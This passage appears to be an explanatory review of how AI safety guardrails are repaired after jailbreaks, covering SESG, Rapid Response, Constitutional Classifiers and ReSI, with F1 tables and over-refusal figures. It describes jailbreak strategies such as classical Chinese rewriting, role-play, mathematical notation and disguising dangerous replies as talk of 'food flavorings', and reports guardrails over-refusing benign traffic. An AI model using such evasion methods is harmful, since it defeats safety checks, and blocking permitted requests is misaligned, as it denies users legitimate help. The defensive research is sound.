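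Pattern matching was nearly as efficient as fine-tuning on unaltered strategies, reducing successful attacks more than 15-fold after one example of each. On altered strategies, pattern matching and the embedding filter lost much more of their advantage than fine-tuning did. A text pattern matches the characters in an attack, which an attacker can change without changing the strategy. In the medicine example, a pattern that looks for "no warnings" would miss a user who asks for a one-word answer.

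With fine-tuning, the attack success rate averaged over both kinds of test fell from 12% with no generated examples to about 1.3% with the full 1,000 attempts per strategy. When there were fewer attempts, Peng and colleagues repeated the examples they had until the training set was the same size, so the improvement came from variety, not from more training. The attack success rate roughly halved for pattern matching and the embedding filter, and barely fell for the defensive suffix.

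The choice of generator mattered less. The generators ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Moving from the weakest to the strongest cut the attack success rate after fine-tuning by about 40%, though the decline wasn't steady. It made little difference to the other defences.

Many of the generated prompts were also wrong. In one case, the generator was supposed to produce a request for bomb-making instructions, but produced a question about how to build a device to alert neighbours in an emergency. The training sets contained about 1,000 prompts for each strategy, so the researchers must have kept nearly all the generator's output. Fine-tuning evidently worked despite some mislabelled prompts, at least for stopping attacks.

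### A weak test of the cost to benign users

A guardrail trained on harmless prompts labelled as harmful might start blocking similar harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues checked for this over-refusal on WildChat, the collection of real conversations. All five defences raised the refusal rate somewhat, and fine-tuning raised it least.

The researchers acknowledge that part of this good result probably comes from fitting the guardrail to WildChat, which its original developers most likely hadn't used. The benign prompts in the training data also came from WildChat, and after training, the researchers set the guardrail's threshold to keep its refusal rate on the training set unchanged.

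WildChat also contains few prompts that resemble the attacks, so a guardrail that blocked every coded message would still do well on it. A better test would have included harmless requests in the same six forms. Rapid Response is therefore only weak evidence that the generated family wasn't too broad, although it is good evidence that a guardrail repaired with such a family can stop unseen variants.

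### SESG, a guardrail that updates in production

SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which Ming and colleagues described in August 2026, deals with several of these weaknesses. It has updated a commercial guardrail since April 2026. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, the security company that sells the guardrail, so they have an interest in the results. The team has released its test sets, so others can check part of the work.

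SESG treats a new form and a new harmful subject as separate problems. For a new form, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, a language model derives rewriting rules from the examples. It then applies the rules to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000 human-labelled requests, half of them harmful. Each rewritten request keeps the original's label. For a new subject, such as help with gambling, the generator imitates the examples directly and varies the details within the subject.

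The benign half of the data also differs between new forms and new subjects. For a new form, it consists mostly of ordinary safe requests in that form, so the guardrail learns that a form such as classical Chinese isn't harmful in itself. Another 20% to 30% are harmless requests that look suspicious. For a new subject, every benign query closely resembles a harmful one on the same topic, such as a question about how banks detect illegal gambling payments. Each round produces about 4,000 queries, half harmful and half benign.

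The system then checks the data at two levels:

1. For each query, a language model checks the label against rules specific to the threat. For gambling, these rules separate betting advice from academic analysis or warnings about addiction, which can share most of their vocabulary. A general question such as "is this harmful?" tends to get the same answer for both.
2. For each batch, the system checks that a new form appears across all ten of the company's categories of harm, and that the benign half has the right mixture.

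Queries or batches that fail go back to the generator for repair.

In the last step before training, SESG filters the queries to focus on the current guardrail's mistakes. The guardrail classifies each query eight times, and a query counts as hard if any classification is wrong or the average confidence is 0.8 or less. SESG keeps every hard query and discards many of the easy ones. It keeps proportionally more easy queries from whichever class, harmful or benign, the guardrail already handles better.

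SESG automates much less of the work before generation. It starts from at least 30 examples and a description of the threat that includes what doesn't count as an instance, and people must confirm both. A program can flag clusters of unusual traffic only if they have at least 30 members, and staff decide whether each cluster represents a real threat. An evaluator with one unsafe medicine verse would have to explain the failure and find 29 more examples before SESG could begin.

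### Results on six threats

Ming and colleagues report six rounds of updates to a guardrail with 1.7 billion parameters, each adding one threat. They score it by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed attacks and wrongly blocked queries:

F1 = 100 × 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful queries caught, FP the number of benign queries blocked, and FN the number of harmful queries missed.

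| Threat | Harmful / benign test queries | F1 before | F1 after six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 1,039 / 898 | 72.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 2,034 / 1,795 | 21.6 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 128 / 56 | 61.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 357 / 399 | 52.4 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 1,260 / 643 | 84.1 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 413 / 497 | 58.0 | 97.0 |

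Earlier repairs lasted through later rounds. No threat's score fell by more than 0.6 points between the round that introduced the threat and the final version of the guardrail, probably because each round retrains the guardrail from its base model on all the data kept so far. The researchers repeated the six rounds on three other base models and saw the same pattern.

The starting scores may exaggerate how bad the guardrail was. Ming and colleagues say they built the test sets from harmful traffic the guardrail had let through and benign traffic it had wrongly flagged. But this can't be exactly true of every set, because the starting guardrail caught 97% of the harmful role-play queries.

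To check that the gains weren't limited to their own traffic, the researchers also reproduced attacks from three published papers, one for each new form. The final guardrail caught about 89% of the classical Chinese attacks, 94% of the role-play attacks and 86% of those in mathematical notation, up from about 60%, 70% and 56% for the starting guardrail. The final rates follow from F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4, because the sets contain no benign queries and so allow no false alarms. For the same reason, a guardrail that blocked everything would score 100.

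The guardrail improved on attacks from outside the company, but it still missed about one in seven of the reproduced mathematical attacks, a gap like the one in Rapid Response.

On six general safety benchmarks, F1 changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points over the six rounds, so the repairs did not noticeably worsen ordinary screening. The guardrail scored 82.7 on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that look unsafe, compared with 92.6 for a larger guardrail.

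### Opposite errors in the starting guardrail

The starting guardrail was too lenient on gambling, where it caught only 42.58% of the harmful queries, and too strict on role-play, where it caught nearly all the harmful queries but also blocked 66.87% of the benign ones. Adding more harmful role-play examples would have been the wrong repair, because the guardrail already treated most role-play queries as harmful.

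Ming and colleagues tested whether how SESG chooses data made a difference. They trained the guardrail on the whole batch, on only the hard queries, and on a version of the batch that kept more easy queries from the side the guardrail handled worse.

| Training data | Gambling: harmful caught | Gambling: benign blocked | Role-play: harmful caught | Role-play: benign blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
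| Starting guardrail | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Whole batch | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard queries only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Reversed proportions | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| SESG's proportions | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

Training only on mistakes was clearly worse. By the paper's formula, about 1,520 of the 2,080 hard gambling queries were harmful, and a guardrail trained only on these hard queries blocked more benign ones. A developer who trains only on collected failures would have the same problem.

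The case for SESG's exact method is weaker. Using the whole batch gave almost the same accuracy. On gambling, SESG caught about seven more harmful queries and blocked two fewer benign ones. Its main benefit was that it needed 30% to 45% less new training data, a reduction that grows in importance when every later round trains on that data again. Someone repairing a single failure could reasonably keep everything that passes the checks.

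### Fourteen of fifteen threats

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had 15 new threats to add, including these six. Using SESG, it closed 14 of them, meaning the updated guardrail met the company's own release standard. A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the previous manual process.

The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. SESG failed twice and handed it to staff. Ming and colleagues blame the models that generate the data, which are weak in such languages. The limit applies to any generated family, because a model can't write good variants in a language it handles poorly, and the model that checks the labels may be no better at reading them. Finding such a failure doesn't help much with repairing it if nobody can produce reliable examples.

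The sample of 15 is also small, so 14 successes are consistent with a long-run success rate from about 68% to nearly 100%. SESG so far handles only single requests or exchanges, so it couldn't repair a failure that depends on a long conversation.

### Noticing that a repair is needed

Ming and colleagues compared SESG with AdaptiveGuard, a system that measures how far a prompt lies from the guardrail's training data and automatically starts a small update if the distance is large (Yang, Fu and colleagues, *AdaptiveGuard*, 2025). In Yang, Fu and colleagues' own tests, it flagged 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks and needed a median of two update steps to reach its best defence against a new attack. After updating, its F1 on familiar data was about 85%.

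AdaptiveGuard depends on new threats looking unusual. In the Sangfor comparison, its detector never flagged false claims about territory or dangerous safety advice, because both read like ordinary text. AdaptiveGuard scored 18.8 and 70.1 on these two threats, compared with 99.1 and 99.2 for SESG. It came much closer to SESG on the three new forms, scoring 92.5 to 94.5, and beat it on the reproduced role-play attacks. In those cases too, the detector had flagged only part of the new data, but Ming and colleagues trained AdaptiveGuard on the whole batch.

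Such a detector would probably also miss the medicine question, because a request for brief advice doesn't look like an attack and the problem appears only in the reply.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a way to keep a detector current with less human labeling. A detector trained once on human labels got worse as jailbreaks changed, so the researchers regularly retrained it on its own labels for new traffic. This worked because the changes were gradual. It would be a poor way to repair a sudden blind spot, because a detector that mistakes a new kind of attack for harmless text would then be trained on that mistake.

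### Starting from written rules

Rapid Response and SESG both start after a failure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from a written list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the list might restrict questions about purifying controlled chemicals and permit questions about school chemistry or household products. A language model generates queries and replies for every category. Other programs then translate and paraphrase them, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The method trains two guardrails on the results, one that checks users' prompts and one that checks the model's replies.

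The written list of permitted content helps limit over-refusal across a whole domain, as matched benign queries do within one family. The researchers found such rules essential. Their prototype had refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, and a much longer list of permitted content was one of the changes that made the system usable.

An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for that prototype, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a domain. Nobody found one. But the prototype refused so much ordinary traffic that the result isn't a fair test of what a usable guardrail can do.

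In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the improved version reduced the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The attacks included types left out of its training data. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which the paper describes as not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, where one would look for signs that a category is too broad.

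In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of the system. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the guardrails unchanged during the demonstration, whereas a developer could ordinarily repair them as attacks appeared.

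### Failures that more data wouldn't repair

Further testing revealed two weaknesses, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to fix in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Some attacks scattered pieces of a harmful request across harmless text and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its reply, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the reply look like a passage about food to the guardrail that checked only replies.

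No family of examples could fully solve the second problem, because the disguised reply may be identical to a harmless one. The researchers instead checked the reply together with the prompt, which the existing prompt guardrail could do without special training.

Human attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate fell by about half, but with so few cases, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. This makes the count less convincing than the explanation of why the change should work.

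The final system adds a first check on the model's activations that takes little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to the full guardrail. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

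The system also disrupted few benign users, flagging 0.05% of real traffic over a month. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. That comparison is generous. The earlier figure came from a guardrail with a different set of rules, and when Cunningham and colleagues ran a system of the older design for their own comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. For future work, they suggest generating examples close to the boundary between permitted and restricted content, which is much the same as SESG's approach to benign data.

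### When to start from a rule and when from an example

A written rule is the better starting point when the developer already knows what would be harmful and waiting for an example would be too dangerous. For instance, a developer can write a rule against explaining how to make a nerve agent without first seeing a model do it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that responding quickly may not be enough when a single harmful output could do great damage, because someone has to observe the first failure before the response can begin.

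An observed example is better when nobody would have thought to write a rule against the failure, as with the medicine verse. But the example alone isn't enough. In their early experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on successful attacks and found that the repair didn't transfer reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. Rapid Response did better by first generating a family and then training a guardrail on it. SESG goes further by having staff study the examples and write down the boundary of each threat, which in effect becomes the rule it generates data from.

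Sharma and colleagues call rapid response a complement to their own guardrails, with written rules covering the harms a developer can foresee and examples covering what the rules missed.

### Deciding whether a repair may ship

Since the controlled edits showed that an instruction caused the medicine failure, the guardrail doesn't need to block the question. It can detect instructions that would exclude a needed warning and tell the model to include the warning anyway. The developer can run four checks before releasing such a guardrail.

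1. Test held-out variants. Before training, the developer sets aside whole topics and forms, and not just a random share of the queries, because random queries from the same generator will resemble the training data. For this family, that might mean keeping back every question about wiring and every request for a one-word answer. If none of 60 held-out queries fails, the true failure rate for queries like them is probably below 5%. The developer should also test some failures from real traffic that no generator wrote.

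2. Test matched benign queries. The developer sends the same benign queries to the old and new versions and counts the errors separately for each kind of match. Suppose harmful replies on the held-out questions fall from 46 in 100 to 3, but the new version adds false warnings to 14 of 100 questions about safe combinations, up from 2. The repair isn't ready, even if the change hardly shows in ordinary traffic.

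3. Retest earlier threats. The new version should still stop what previous repairs stopped, and the developer should compare it with an original or best earlier version as well as the current one. SESG allows a drop of up to five F1 points on any earlier threat in each round, so several acceptable losses could add up to a large one, although this hasn't happened so far.

4. Prepare to revert. The developer keeps the old version ready to use, and decides in advance what would bring it back, such as a given rise in refusals or in complaints about false warnings. Running the new version on live traffic without letting it act, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month, gives an early estimate of both its alarms and its mistakes.

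A single combined score can't replace the first two checks. SESG releases an update if F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and scores on earlier threats haven't dropped too much. On its role-play test set, a guardrail that caught every harmful query could block 130 of the 643 benign ones, about 20%, and still have an F1 of 95.1. The guardrail that Sangfor released did far better, but the rule didn't require it to.

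*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets separate conditions for repairs to the language model itself. Each candidate must be safer than the current model. It must also answer benign requests as readily and follow instructions as well as the original model, within a set tolerance. When a candidate refuses too much, the system adds benign counterparts of the harmful training examples and tries again. If no candidate passes, the system keeps the current model.

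Across four models, the average success rate of a multi-turn attack that wasn't used in training fell from 86% to 31%. Two models answered more of XSTest's safe prompts, and the other two answered 2.8 percentage points fewer. One model, Ministral, also lost about five points on a scientific reasoning test that wasn't among the release conditions, so a developer has to include any ability they care about in those conditions.

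If a repaired guardrail fails any check, the old one stays in place and the repair is tried again with new data. SESG makes this easy by training every version from the same base model, so nothing from a discarded update carries over to the next version.
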